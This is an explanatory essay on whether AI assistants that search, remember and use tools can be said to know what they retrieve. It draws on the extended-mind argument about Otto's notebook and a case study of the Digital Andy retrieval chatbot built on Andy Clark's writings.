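# Extended and distributed knowledge in AI systems that search, remember and use tools

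## What it means to ask whether an AI system knows what it looks up

Extended knowledge is knowledge that a person has partly thanks to something outside the head, such as a notebook. Distributed knowledge is whatever follows from the combined knowledge of a group's members, even if no single member knows it. Philosophers and logicians developed both ideas with people in mind. Both are now relevant to AI assistants, because many no longer answer from a trained language model alone. They search the web, query databases, keep notes between conversations, run code and pass subtasks to other models. It is unclear whether such an assistant knows what these components return and, if it does, which part of it knows. The answer affects judgments of the assistant's honesty, because nobody can judge whether a speaker is honest without some view of what the speaker believes.

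Suppose a user asks an assistant three times, under different arrangements, which street the Museum of Modern Art in New York is on. Each time the assistant replies "53rd Street".

The first time, the assistant has neither search nor notes, so its reply comes from the weights. These are the numbers inside a language model that training adjusted until the model predicted text well. Information stored in the weights is called parametric memory. The trained model without search, tools, notes or retrieved documents is called the bare model, and it is the only part of the assistant that could have known the address.

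The second time, software around the model sends the question to a search engine and pastes a page from the museum's website into the context, which is the text the model can read while it produces an answer. The model replies with the street given on the page. The reply alone doesn't show whether the model would have given the same answer without the page. One person will say that the model knew the address once the page was in its context. Another will say that the search engine, page and model knew it together, as one system. A third will say that only the people who run the museum's website knew it, and that the assistant repeated what they had written.

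The third time, the address comes from a note. Weeks earlier the user mentioned the museum, and the assistant saved a line about it in a file, which the software now loads into the context. Saving the line did not change the model's weights, so they contain no record of the model having written it. Did the assistant know the address during the weeks when the file was only stored on a disk?

### How pages, tool results and notes reach a model

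The second arrangement is a simple case of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages from an outside store and places them in the context before the model answers. When the store is a collection of documents, a typical system works as follows.

1. Software splits the documents into passages, often a few paragraphs long.
2. An embedding model, a neural network separate from the one that writes the answer, turns each passage into a vector, that is, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. The software keeps the vectors in an index.
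3. When a question comes in, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software finds the passages whose vectors lie nearest.
4. The software inserts those passages into the context, usually with an instruction to answer from them.
5. The language model generates its answer from the question and the passages together.

"Nearest" commonly means "pointing in the most similar direction". For a question vector $q$ and a passage vector $d$, the software computes the cosine of the angle between them,

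$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert},$$

and keeps the few passages with the highest values. With toy vectors of two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a visitor page at (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, while a page about opera at (4, −3) gives 0. The visitor page goes into the context and the opera page stays out.

The method works because such networks, when trained on large amounts of text, give nearby vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) traces the idea to the distributional hypothesis of 1950s linguistics, which holds that such words tend to have similar meanings. Passage vectors extend the idea to longer stretches of text. Nearness therefore reflects similarity of subject and wording. A page that gives the wrong street can be as near to the question as one that gives the right street, and none of the five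 steps checks which is correct.

In a tool call, the model starts the lookup itself by generating a short piece of structured text that names a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator, and supplies its inputs. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the code around the model the harness, and define an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. The harness recognises the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and lets the model continue. This loop can repeat many times without a person stepping in. The model only produces and receives text, and other software does everything in between.

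Agent memory is a store outside the model's weights, sometimes just a text file, where a system writes notes that it can read in later sessions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such designs, describes memory as changing the model's task from recovering the relevant history from its parameters to recognising and using a selection that the memory system has already retrieved. Retrieval therefore matters more than storage capacity, because a stored note can't influence the answer if the software fails to fetch it.

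### Belief, knowledge and honesty

On the usual view, a belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and helps to guide what its owner does. Most beliefs are not in use most of the time. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is in France. Philosophers call this a standing or dispositional belief, and they call a belief occurrent when its owner has it in mind at that moment.

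Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggest that a language model's standing representations would be in its weights, which don't change while people use the model, and its occurrent ones in its activations, the temporary numerical states that a prompt produces. The saved note about the museum persists as a standing belief does, but it is stored in a file and affects the activations only when software fetches it, so it fits neither description.

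Knowledge takes more than belief. The belief has to be true, and it has to rest on something suitable, so that the believer is not right by luck. In a rough formula, a subject $S$ knows a proposition $p$ when

$$p \text{ is true} \;\wedge\; S \text{ believes } p \;\wedge\; S\text{'s belief in } p \text{ is suitably grounded.}$$

Most of the disagreement is about the third clause. In a familiar example, of the kind Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963, a man looks across a field and sees what he takes to be a sheep. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep stands out of sight behind it. The man's belief that there is a sheep in the field is true and he has a reason for it, yet he seems not to know it.

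*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) takes five definitions of knowledge from the philosophical literature and turns each into a condition that a language model might meet. The most lenient defines knowledge as true belief, but a model believes a proposition only if it also believes whatever follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. Another definition requires the model to have a justification, which it could provide by, for example, citing sources in its answer. That would favour an assistant that cites a museum's page over one that answers from its weights. In the paper's survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two professions preferred different definitions, so some disputes about what models know are partly about what "know" means.

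Much technical work uses a looser standard than any of these. Since 2019, many researchers have counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may complete that sentence with Berlin but answer Hamburg when the sentence is reworded. Hardly anyone would say that a person who did this knew the capital of Germany.

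Honesty is agreement between what a speaker asserts and what that speaker believes or knows. Factuality is agreement between the assertion and the facts, or a given reference text, whatever the speaker believes. Suppose a search engine returns a page that misprints 53rd Street as 51st Street, and the assistant repeats the error. The reply is false, although it matches the page. Whether it is honest depends on what the assistant believes. If the assistant's belief is whatever its weights encode, and they encode 53rd Street, then it has asserted something it does not believe. If it came to believe what it read on the page, it has made an honest mistake. The reply is the same in both cases, which is a difficulty for any test of honesty.

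### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that a belief can sit outside the head predates these AI systems. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with the video game Tetris, in which a player has to judge whether a falling shape will fit a slot. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate the shape in their imagination, but only about 300 to rotate it on the screen, including the time to select the button. They rotate it on the screen partly to find out whether it fits. If a player had a neural implant that performed the rotation as fast as the computer does, it would be natural to count the implant's work as part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to treat the button differently, unless one assumes that thinking stops at the skull, which is the point in dispute.

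They drew from such cases what philosophers now call the parity principle, which holds that if some part of the world functions as a process we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, then it is part of the cognitive process. A critic could accept this about processing and still hold that beliefs exist only in the head. The second half of the argument is about memory.

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She had a standing belief that it was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears about the exhibition, he finds the address in his notebook and goes there. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before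 he looked, because the notebook entry does for him what memory does for Inga.

One could instead say that Otto believed only that the museum was at whatever address his notebook gave, and formed a belief about 53rd Street when he read it. Clark and Chalmers replied that this explanation takes "one step too many". We don't explain Inga's walk by saying that she wants to see the exhibition, believes the museum is at whatever address she remembers, and remembers 53rd Street. The extra step about memory would appear in every explanation of what she does and add nothing to any of them. Otto's notebook is just as constant a part of his life, so mentioning it each time is just as unnecessary. The argument is about which description best explains behaviour, so it is weaker wherever the notebook is not a constant and mentioning it helps explain what the person does.

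Clark and Chalmers also imagined a twin of Otto, identical to him from the skin inwards, whose notebook gives the museum's address as 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street. On their view, the two men have different beliefs because their notebooks differ.

One objection to saying that Otto believes what is in his notebook is that a thief could take it. Clark and Chalmers replied that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and too much drink can interfere with her memory, but she still has the belief in the meantime. Another objection is that Otto has to perceive the entry, while Inga simply recalls. They replied that calling Otto's reading "perception" assumes that the notebook is outside the system, which is the point in dispute. The first reply is more convincing, because an opponent can answer the second by saying that Clark and Chalmers assume the notebook is part of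 the system.

How far does the conclusion reach? Clark and Chalmers listed four features of Otto's case that make talk of belief apt. They serve as the integration conditions for any outside resource:

1. Constant use: Otto rarely acts on a matter covered by the notebook without consulting it.
2. Easy access: the information is directly available, without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement: when he retrieves an entry, he accepts it at once.
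4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers doubted their fourth condition, that the person must have consciously endorsed the information in the past. A person can perhaps acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever endorsing it. If so, past endorsement isn't necessary for belief. In a footnote, they considered dropping this condition along with every other appeal to history. The question matters a good deal for AI systems because a document store often holds text that neither the model nor the system's builders ever examined line by line.

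Clark and Chalmers did not claim that their conditions for extended belief settle every case. They asked whether Otto believes an entry that someone else has slipped into his notebook, whether a reader believes the contents of a page before reading it, and whether a person's cognitive state is spread across the Internet, and they declined to give categorical answers. The fewer of the conditions a case meets, the less clearly the notion of belief applies. In intermediate cases there may be no fact of the matter, or the answer may depend on the standards used. They said that for most people the Internet would probably fail several of the conditions, while certain files on one's own computer might meet them. A guidebook that Otto consulted once would not give him a standing belief.

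The three museum answers roughly match these examples. Parametric memory resembles Inga's memory, the saved note resembles Otto's notebook, and the page from the search engine is closest to the guidebook. But whether a working retrieval system meets the four conditions depends on details of its design and use.

### Three candidate knowers

Otto is clearly the believer in Clark and Chalmers's example. They described him as an extended system, a biological organism coupled with outside resources, but the organism was already a person with beliefs and desires before he used a notebook. An AI assistant has no such obvious centre, and one can draw the boundary around the knower in three places.

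The narrowest candidate for the knower is the bare model. It has whatever its weights encode, whether or not anyone is using it, and retrieved pages and notes reach it from outside, much as a letter reaches a person. But the philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a belief must be open to revision in the face of strong counter-evidence, and frozen weights do not change in response to evidence.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model does adapt to material in its context, since it can take up a correction and answer accordingly for the rest of the conversation. They grant that on Helton's premises this may leave language models with occurrent beliefs and no standing ones. The reply helps the case for the second candidate, the model together with its context. This knower can revise its beliefs, but it is short-lived, and it knows about the misprinted page only while the page is in the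 context. Chalmers defends something close to this in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He holds that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. He credits this entity with "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are beliefs in the full sense.

The widest candidate is the deployed system, meaning the model together with everything that shapes what the user sees, including instructions, retrieval, tools, memory, filters and interface. Some engineers have used the extended mind thesis to argue for this candidate. *The Library Theorem* (2026) treats a language model with an indexed file store as a different cognitive system from the model without one, on the grounds that the store plays the same role a larger context would play. On this account, if the model ignores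 the index and answers from its weights, the extended system no longer exists and only the model is left.

*Memory in the Loop* (2026) describes an agent whose surrounding code consults a store before every action and acts on what it finds, so that endorsement is guaranteed "by construction". The code does the endorsing, and the model's readiness to trust the store plays little part. This is a reason to think that, if anything meets the condition, the deployed system does.

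If a deployed system counts as believing everything it can access, then an assistant with a search engine believes most of the web, including claims that contradict each other, before anyone has typed a question. Philosophers call this objection cognitive bloat, and it is why the integration conditions have to exclude some of what the system can access.

### The view that models know nothing

All three candidates presuppose that something in or around a language model can know things. Goddu, Noë and Thompson deny this in *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), a letter replying to Yildirim and Paul's *From task structures to world models* (2023). Yildirim and Paul had credited language models with "instrumental knowledge", defined by linguistic and task-based abilities, and had asked how far it might include models of the world.

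Goddu and her co-authors argue that language models are tools, as maps and abacuses are. "The map does not know the way home", they write, and the abacus is not clever at arithmetic. The knowledge needed to make and use such tools belongs to the people who make and use them. A map is not even ignorant, because only something capable of knowing can be ignorant. In their view, language models have no tasks of their own, and their answers count as true and relevant only by the standards of the people who read them.

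The second argument is that no amount of successful prediction amounts to having the idea of one thing making another happen. Someone who watches coloured lights on a wall go green, yellow, red, green, yellow, red can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside the window produces them, or what would change the sequence. On this view, people acquire the idea by acting and seeing what their actions change.

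Both arguments apply to the deployed system as much as to the bare model, just as a map with a gazetteer bound into the back is still a map. They also expose a limit of the Otto case. Clark and Chalmers said that Otto believes things with the notebook's help, not that the notebook believes them. The extended mind thesis is about extending a mind that already exists, so if a language model has no mind, there is still none to extend after a database is added. The thesis might still apply to the user, with the assistant as the notebook.

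The argument from prediction is the weaker of the two. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call one version of it the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a trained model only predicts the next word because training rewards that prediction. A model may come to represent the world because doing so helps it predict. Their main example is a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A simple classifier could then read the state of each square from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent according to Goldstein and Levinstein. When researchers altered the activations for one square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised sequences. However, Othello is a closed game with fixed rules, and later analysis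 suggested that the model relied more on a collection of local rules of thumb than on a single coherent representation of the board.

Budding gives the most exact account of what knowledge in the weights could be. She borrows the concept of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Martin Davies and places it between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A system has explicit knowledge when it consults a stored statement and the statement causes the output. It merely conforms to a rule when its behaviour fits the rule, however the behaviour comes about. It has tacit knowledge when one internal structure accounts for a family of related answers. For example, a network would tacitly know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if a single common cause produced both that answer and related ones, such as that one goes to Paris to see the tower. If it had memorised each answer separately, it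 would only conform to the rule.

Changing the common cause should reveal the difference, because all the related answers should change together while unrelated ones stay the same. Budding finds this pattern in experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 on an early model, GPT-J. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin also describes a walk to the tower that passes the Brandenburg Gate. She calls the evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes changed unrelated answers or failed to carry over to related ones, and a later study found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether the first researchers had located the fact. She also sets aside the question of whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in any stronger sense.

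In discussing older rule-based programs, she counts the statements in a database that a program consults as the program's explicit knowledge. By the same definition, an assistant that retrieves the sentence about 53rd Street and answers because of it has explicit knowledge of the address, while the bare model has tacit knowledge at best. Many people's first impression is the opposite, that the weights hold the real knowledge and the database is only an aid. But explicit knowledge in this sense doesn't require belief, and even a vending machine with a price list would have it.

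Goldstein and Levinstein focus on belief. They test language models against five philosophical conditions on mental representation, including that internal states carry information about the world and cause behaviour, and conclude that the models meet all five. They leave open whether these representations amount to beliefs. Beliefs come with desires and dispositions to act, and the evidence that models have these is mixed. Coding agents break a goal into parts, write and test software over many steps, and revise the plan when it fails, which looks like the behaviour of something with beliefs about the code. But their goals come from the user's prompt, and the agents Goldstein and Levinstein consider carry nothing over from one session to the next. Small changes in wording can also produce large changes in a model's answers. This could show that the model has no stable belief. Goldstein and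 Levinstein mention another reading, on which the belief is stable but the model sometimes says something else, so the instability would be evidence of lying.

None of this refutes the comparison to a map and an abacus. Goddu and her colleagues could accept every experiment on internal representations and reply that a map's contour lines represent hills well, though the map knows nothing about hills. If the evidence from agents grew stronger, however, they would have to give up the claim that such systems never do anything of their own. Their case depends on these systems lacking agency, a question that Goldstein and Levinstein say is unresolved.

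Millière and Buckner describe a spectrum of positions on whether language models have beliefs. At one end is the view that attributing beliefs to them is a category error. Next to it is the view that talk of their beliefs is a useful fiction, and at the far end is the view that answering questions is enough for a system to have the beliefs that answering requires. Experiments can provide some evidence for one position over another, but part of the disagreement is about what belief is. The arguments about notebooks, testimony, credit and assertion concern what follows if such systems can know anything, so they do not resolve this disagreement.

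## A chatbot with a philosopher's works in a database

Andy Clark, who invented Otto with David Chalmers, later worked on a chatbot that has something like Otto's notebook. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe Digital Andy, which answers questions about Clark's philosophy using passages from his books and articles. They ask whether the chatbot and its database form one extended system, as Otto and his notebook do according to Clark and Chalmers. They suggest that readers who object to calling a chatbot's workings cognitive can call them computational instead, which leaves the question of where the system ends unchanged. They conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, for a reason that may not apply to newer designs.

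In an earlier project, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned a model to make a chatbot version of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen texts, which changes its weights. This resembles a student memorising Dennett's work. Digital Andy instead leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps Clark's writings in a database outside the model.

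They collected 58 publications (7 books, 34 journal articles and 17 contributions to edited works), which came to almost 980,000 words after they removed footnotes and reference lists. They split the text in two ways. Splitting at paragraph breaks gave 7,931 chunks averaging 156 tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), and splitting at section headings gave 1,086 chunks averaging 1,146 tokens. The embedding vector for each chunk had 1,536 numbers.

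When a user types a question, a program called the Digital Andy App fetches the 20 nearest paragraphs or the 5 nearest sections, depending on a setting. It puts them into a prompt with the question and sends it to GPT-3.5, a model on OpenAI's servers. The prompt includes instructions for the model to answer as Andy Clark and to use the retrieved information without mentioning that it is doing so.

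### What the chatbot answered

Smart and colleagues wrote 20 questions about Clark's work and put them to the same model under four conditions. Two conditions used retrieval, one from paragraphs and the other from sections. In the other two, they switched retrieval off and told the model either to answer as Clark or to be a helpful assistant. They also asked questions outside the list, including one about Clark's cat, Lolo. The table gives the results for the Lolo question and for two questions from the list, one about Otto and one about "wideware", Clark's word for things outside the brain that do part of a person's thinking.

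| Condition | "What is wideware?" | "Who is Otto?" | Clark's cat Lolo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of paragraphs | Answered in line with Clark's usage | Identified the man with the notebook | Recognised the cat |
| Retrieval of sections | Answered in line with Clark's usage | Identified the man with the notebook | Did not recognise that Clark had a cat |
| No retrieval, told to answer as Clark | Correct | Correct | Did not recognise that Clark had a cat |
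| No retrieval, told to be a helpful assistant | Not familiar with the word | Remarked on the Germanic origins of the name | Did not recognise that Clark had a cat |

The clearest evidence that the database contributed something is that the model recognised the cat Lolo only when it had the right paragraph to read. Sections did worse because none of those the App retrieved mentioned the cat, according to a log of the retrieved chunks. The top paragraph came from a 2003 book that mentions Lolo by name. The vector for a long passage reflects its general subject and tends to lose small details such as a pet's name. At average lengths, five sections hold about 5,700 tokens and twenty paragraphs about 3,100, so the model may well have had more of Clark's text to read when it failed.

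The authors were surprised by how well the model did without the database. When instructed to answer as Clark, it could explain both wideware and Otto, so its training data very probably included some of his philosophy or discussion of it. Yet with the plainer instruction, the same weights produced a statement that the model was not familiar with the word "wideware". A model's denial that it knows something is therefore poor evidence about what its weights hold. Its answer about Otto under the plainer instruction is easier to explain, since a remark about the name was a reasonable reply without any hint that the question concerned Clark.

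This evidence is thin. Smart and colleagues ran the questions once, on 26 December 2023, took the first reply to each, and judged the replies informally themselves. Such models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single "not familiar" could be due to chance. They say that the system works just as well with later models such as GPT-4o, but they report results only for the older GPT-3.5, so we can infer little from the scores about current assistants. The design, however, is simple enough to compare with Otto's notebook point by point.

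### How the database compares with the notebook

Digital Andy meets the condition of constant use more fully than Otto does. Otto might forget to look something up, but when retrieval is on, the App searches the database for every question. It would fetch twenty paragraphs of Clark even for a question about the weather. However, the line of code behind this regularity guarantees only that the passages reach the model, not that they guide its answers the way Otto's notebook guides what he does.

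Ease of access is a matter of degree, and in this database it varies between entries. Clark and Chalmers imagined a friend of Inga's called Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind. They say she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can retrieve the address, but they would hesitate to say so if she had to struggle for it, with mixed results. Both versions of the database contained the text about Lolo, but Digital Andy retrieved it from only one. If Digital Andy has beliefs in its database, changing the length of the chunks changes what it believes.

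It is harder to judge whether the model automatically endorses what it receives. The App doesn't check the passages, and the prompt tells the model to use them, but that doesn't show that the model complies. The prompt also tells the model to play Clark, so it may state a claim without accepting it. Automatic acceptance is questionable in a system that ought to check its sources, though the risk is small when the store holds one author's published work. The model also never endorsed these sentences in the past, although Clark did when he published them.

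The philosopher Robert Rupert thought that constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement were too easy to satisfy. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), he imagined that Otto can call directory assistance, where an operator is always available, answers without difficulty, and gives him numbers that he accepts at once. By those three conditions, Otto already believes the telephone number of everyone in the directory, which Rupert called absurd. Digital Andy's database is in one respect more like the directory than the notebook, because the model did not help compile it. So even if the database met all three conditions, that alone would be weak support for calling its contents beliefs.

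### The redundancy problem

Otto needs his notebook because he doesn't remember the address. GPT-3.5, however, already had much of the information in the database, at least about wideware and Otto. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem. If the model's weights can supply an answer without the database, it is unclear whether the database is part of the system that answers.

Smart and colleagues reply by changing the original story. Suppose that Inga, whose memory is fine, also carries a notebook and consults it before walking to the museum. The entry guides her exactly as Otto's guides him, so it seems irrelevant that she could have remembered the address. Similarly, those who count pen and paper as part of the thinking when someone works out 777 × 999 do not change their minds on learning that the person might have managed it mentally. Smart and colleagues conclude that redundancy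 is harmless in itself. It would matter only if the model answered from its weights without using the retrieved passages, as if Inga had opened the notebook and then relied on her memory.

They offer two reasons to think that the model did use the passages. First, a few replies referred to the retrieved information even though the prompt forbade it. Second, the content of the replies changed when retrieval was used. Clark has written on the Dark Room Problem, the puzzle of why a creature whose brain works to minimise surprise does not simply find a dark room and stay there. The model's replies connected this puzzle with predictive processing, the theory of the brain that gives rise to it, only when retrieval was used.

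This is reasonable evidence that the database influenced some answers, but it leaves open whether the database influenced the answer about wideware, which the model got right with or without it. A better test would follow the story of Otto's twin, whose notebook has the wrong street. Researchers could change the cat's name in the database and see whether the model's answer changed too. Smart and colleagues report no such test. The cat's name is an easy case, because the model could not otherwise identify the cat. Changing the definition of wideware would be a harder test, because the database would then conflict with the model's weights. Researchers can also look for a passage's influence inside the network.

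Some later evidence suggests that retrieved text can suppress information a model would otherwise have used. Marinov (2026), in *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research*, describes experiments from 2025 in which Cheng and colleagues first checked that models had certain information in their weights and then added text to the context. On questions that required specific scientific knowledge, the models failed to use the information they had in more than 60 per cent of cases, whether the added text contradicted it or merely supplemented it. Inga can presumably still use her memory when she reads her notebook, but a language model may not be able to use its parametric memory when it reads retrieved text. If so, the model relies on the database more than the word "redundancy" suggests.

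The redundancy also depends on the choice of philosopher. Smart and colleagues point out that if the database had held unpublished writings, the model's weights would have contained nothing of the kind. So we cannot conclude from redundancy that retrieval systems in general are not extended.

### The agency problem

The negative verdict came from a different feature of Digital Andy. GPT-3.5 does not start the process that is supposed to extend its mind, which Smart and colleagues call the agency problem. The App receives the question, searches the database, writes the prompt, sends it to the model and shows the user the reply. Otto, by contrast, opens the notebook himself when he wants to visit the museum.

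They considered a version in which George looks things up for Otto. If George is answering Otto's request, or watching him closely enough to anticipate his needs, then perhaps the notebook still holds Otto's beliefs and George is part of the network that makes this so. But the App does not serve the model in this way, and if anything the model serves the App. Since every exchange begins and ends with the App, one could call the model an extension of the App as easily as the reverse. They conclude, with some hesitation, that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended system. A footnote adds that the authors disagree about the importance and implications of the agency problem, and that the text gives the view of Smart, the lead author, but it does not name anyone who disagrees with him.

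Who starts the search may matter less than the argument assumes. A smell can remind Inga of an address without her trying to remember it, and the memory is still hers. Smart could answer that the smell works through processes in Inga's own brain, while the App is a separate program. But this answer presupposes that the boundary lies around the model, which is what the two sides disagree about.

The paper uses the name "Digital Andy" for two different things. In describing the design, it applies the name to the model together with the retrieved information, but in discussing agency, it applies the name to the model alone. If the candidate is the model alone, the App's searches are started from outside it. If the candidate is the deployed system, the App is one of its parts, so the system starts its own searches. This removes the agency problem, but it also means that the database was part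 of the candidate from the start, so nothing has been extended.

### When the model starts the search

The verdict applies to systems that search before the model has done anything. Write $M$ for the model, $R$ for retrieval and $q$ for the user's question. Digital Andy's answer is then

$$a=M(q,R(q)),$$

and the choice of passages depends on the question alone. In what Smart and colleagues call active RAG, the model can either answer from its weights or call for a search. When it calls for one, the order is

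$$s=M(q),\qquad a=M(q,s,R(s)),$$

where $s$ is something that the model generates and that sets off the search, such as a query. The model may repeat the step several times before it answers.

In the research they cite, whether the model searches depends on the probabilities it assigns to the words of a first attempt. Low probabilities suggest that the weights will not yield a good answer. In the tool calls now common, the model writes the request itself. Smart and colleagues think active RAG deals with both of the problems they raise. The search is not redundant, because the model searches only when its own memory seems likely to fall short, and the agency problem does not apply, because the model controls the search.

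The argument for the verdict against Digital Andy no longer holds after this change. Other software still carries out the search, but it does so at the model's request, as George might for Otto. The version that uses word probabilities is less clear, because the surrounding code can compare a number with a threshold. Even so, this resembles George watching Otto and anticipating his needs, which Smart and colleagues were also prepared to accept.

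Active RAG removes the agency problem, but that alone does not make the model like Otto. Otto consults his notebook because he wants to see an exhibition, and the ability to call a search engine does not give a model any such desire. Active RAG also makes the condition of constant use harder to meet, because a model that searches only when it is unsure will often answer without searching. Clark and Chalmers said that the entries in a personal organiser count less clearly as beliefs if the owner often acts without consulting it.

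If a system controls its own search, that supports the claim that the search was part of the process that produced the answer. It is weak evidence that the system already believed what the search returned, because a person who chooses to go to a library does not necessarily believe what a book says before she opens it.

### A store inside the network

Some designs have no separate program to start the search at all. Smart and colleagues quote a passage from a 2023 book by Clark about differentiable neural computers, networks that DeepMind introduced in 2016. Such a network has a table of numbers that it can write to and read from. To read by content, it produces a vector $k$ and compares it with each row $m_i$ of the table, using the same cosine measure that many retrieval systems use. Each row receives a weight

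$$w_i=\frac{e^{\beta\cos(k,m_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\cos(k,m_j)}},$$

and the network reads the weighted sum of the rows, $\sum_i w_i m_i$. The number $\beta$, which the network also produces, determines how strongly it favours the best match. With the toy vectors of the museum example, $k=(3,4)$ and rows (4, 3) and (4, −3), the cosines are again 0.96 and 0. If $\beta=5$, the weights are about 0.99 and 0.01, so the network reads almost exactly the first row. Training adjusts how the network reads and writes along with everything else that it does.

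Clark's example is a network that plans journeys on the London Underground using a map of the lines stored in its table. He calls such networks "extended computing" systems and regards them as a minimal case of the kind of loop he and Chalmers had in mind. They avoid the agency problem because the network reads the table as a step in its own computation, without a separate process converting the contents into text and passing them to it.

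But it also becomes hard to say in what sense the store is external. Digital Andy's database works with any model, as its makers note, because it consists of ordinary English that the App can paste into any prompt. The table in a differentiable neural computer is in a format that one network learned to use. This makes the table a better candidate than the database for being part of that network's memory, but an opponent of Clark could accept this and say that the table is an internal component. The Underground planner is therefore less useful than it looks as a test of whether minds extend beyond their boundaries.

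### Does being connected to a mind make something part of it?

Active RAG and built-in stores connect a model more closely to its information. One well-known objection is that no degree of connection would be enough to make that information part of the model's mind. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa illustrate the objection with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that something is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract, for example, are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it. However, their earlier article, *The bounds of cognition* (2001), allowed that thinking could extend beyond the brain and body, and denied only that anyone had shown that it does.

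Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, reply that this misstates the argument. The claim is that Otto's brain and notebook together make up a third thing, not that the notebook becomes part of his brain. They also think the pencil is a badly chosen example. A mathematician who writes "2 + 2 = 4" works out the answer first and then records it, but in long multiplication on paper, the position of the figures helps to produce the answer. The paragraph about Lolo clearly helped to produce Digital Andy's reply. The passages about wideware may have been more like a record of a sum the model could already do.

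On this account the puzzle of whether the App extends the model or the model extends the App also goes away, since both are parts of the deployed system. But Adams and Maher admit that a question remains, because a bungee jumper and his cord are also a coupled system, yet none of his thinking spreads into the cord. They propose that a coupled system thinks only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means, which requires it to be able to criticise itself. Digital Andy fails that standard, whoever starts the search, because nothing in it compares an answer with Clark's texts and corrects it. This requirement is in tension with the idea that one automatically trusts the parts of one's own mind.

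Adams and Aizawa prefer a test based on meaning. They call content derived if it depends on an agreement, as when a stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it should. Thoughts do not get their meaning this way, and Adams and Aizawa hold that a process with no underived content is not cognitive. Clark objected that people think with mental images of overlapping circles, in which the overlap stands for shared members by convention. Adams and Aizawa replied that a convention fixes the meaning of the circles on paper, but that this does not show it fixes the meaning of the mental image. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), Clark maintained that their positive theory counts against extended minds only if implausible further claims are added.

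The test's result for Digital Andy depends on whether the states of GPT-3.5 have any underived content. The English sentences in the database clearly have derived content. If the model's states also have only derived content, the model fails the test along with the database, and there is no mind to extend. If the model's states have some content of their own, the whole loop of question, search and answer involves some underived content, and the test does not exclude the loop. Adams and Aizawa could answer that the database's part of the loop involves none, but that assumes the parts should be tested separately.

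Rupert offers an alternative, embedded cognition, that keeps most of what is attractive in Clark's view. It holds that thinking depends heavily, and often in unexpected ways, on things outside the body, but that those things are tools the thinker uses. Thinking can depend on something that isn't part of it, just as understanding the German invasion of Poland requires knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, which was not part of the invasion. Since the embedded view explains the same facts with less revision of ordinary ideas, Rupert thinks it should be preferred unless the extended view explains something more. He doubts that it does, because external records work so differently from human memory. For example, keeping track of a conversation by writing it all down and leafing back through the pages would ruin the conversation.

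Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, replies that we should expect such differences if the extended view is right. People use external records because these can do things that brains cannot, such as keeping a long text stable, and the two kinds of process accomplish more together than either would alone. GPT-3.5 likewise had the outline of Clark's philosophy in its weights but needed the database for details about the cat. But Rowlands grants that once similarity is no longer the test, defenders of the extended view must explain what makes a process cognitive. His own account requires the process to handle information, to make available something that was unavailable before, and to belong to someone or something. Digital Andy's retrieval meets the first two conditions. The third raises the agency problem again, because the retrieval might belong to the model,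 to the deployed system or to nobody.

Clark and Chalmers complain about a needless extra step in explaining what Otto does, and their complaint applies to the embedded view as well. But for Digital Andy the step is often needed, because nobody could explain why the chatbot knew of Lolo in one setting and not in another without looking at the log of retrieved chunks. Psychologists also have to mention Inga's memory when they explain why she forgot something, and she still has beliefs. But Inga's friends can usually predict what she will say without knowing how her memory works, while predicting Digital Andy's answers about Clark's less famous remarks requires knowing the chunk length, the number of results and the wording of the question. As long as that is so, the embedded description fits Digital Andy better.

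## An agent that relies on notes it wrote earlier

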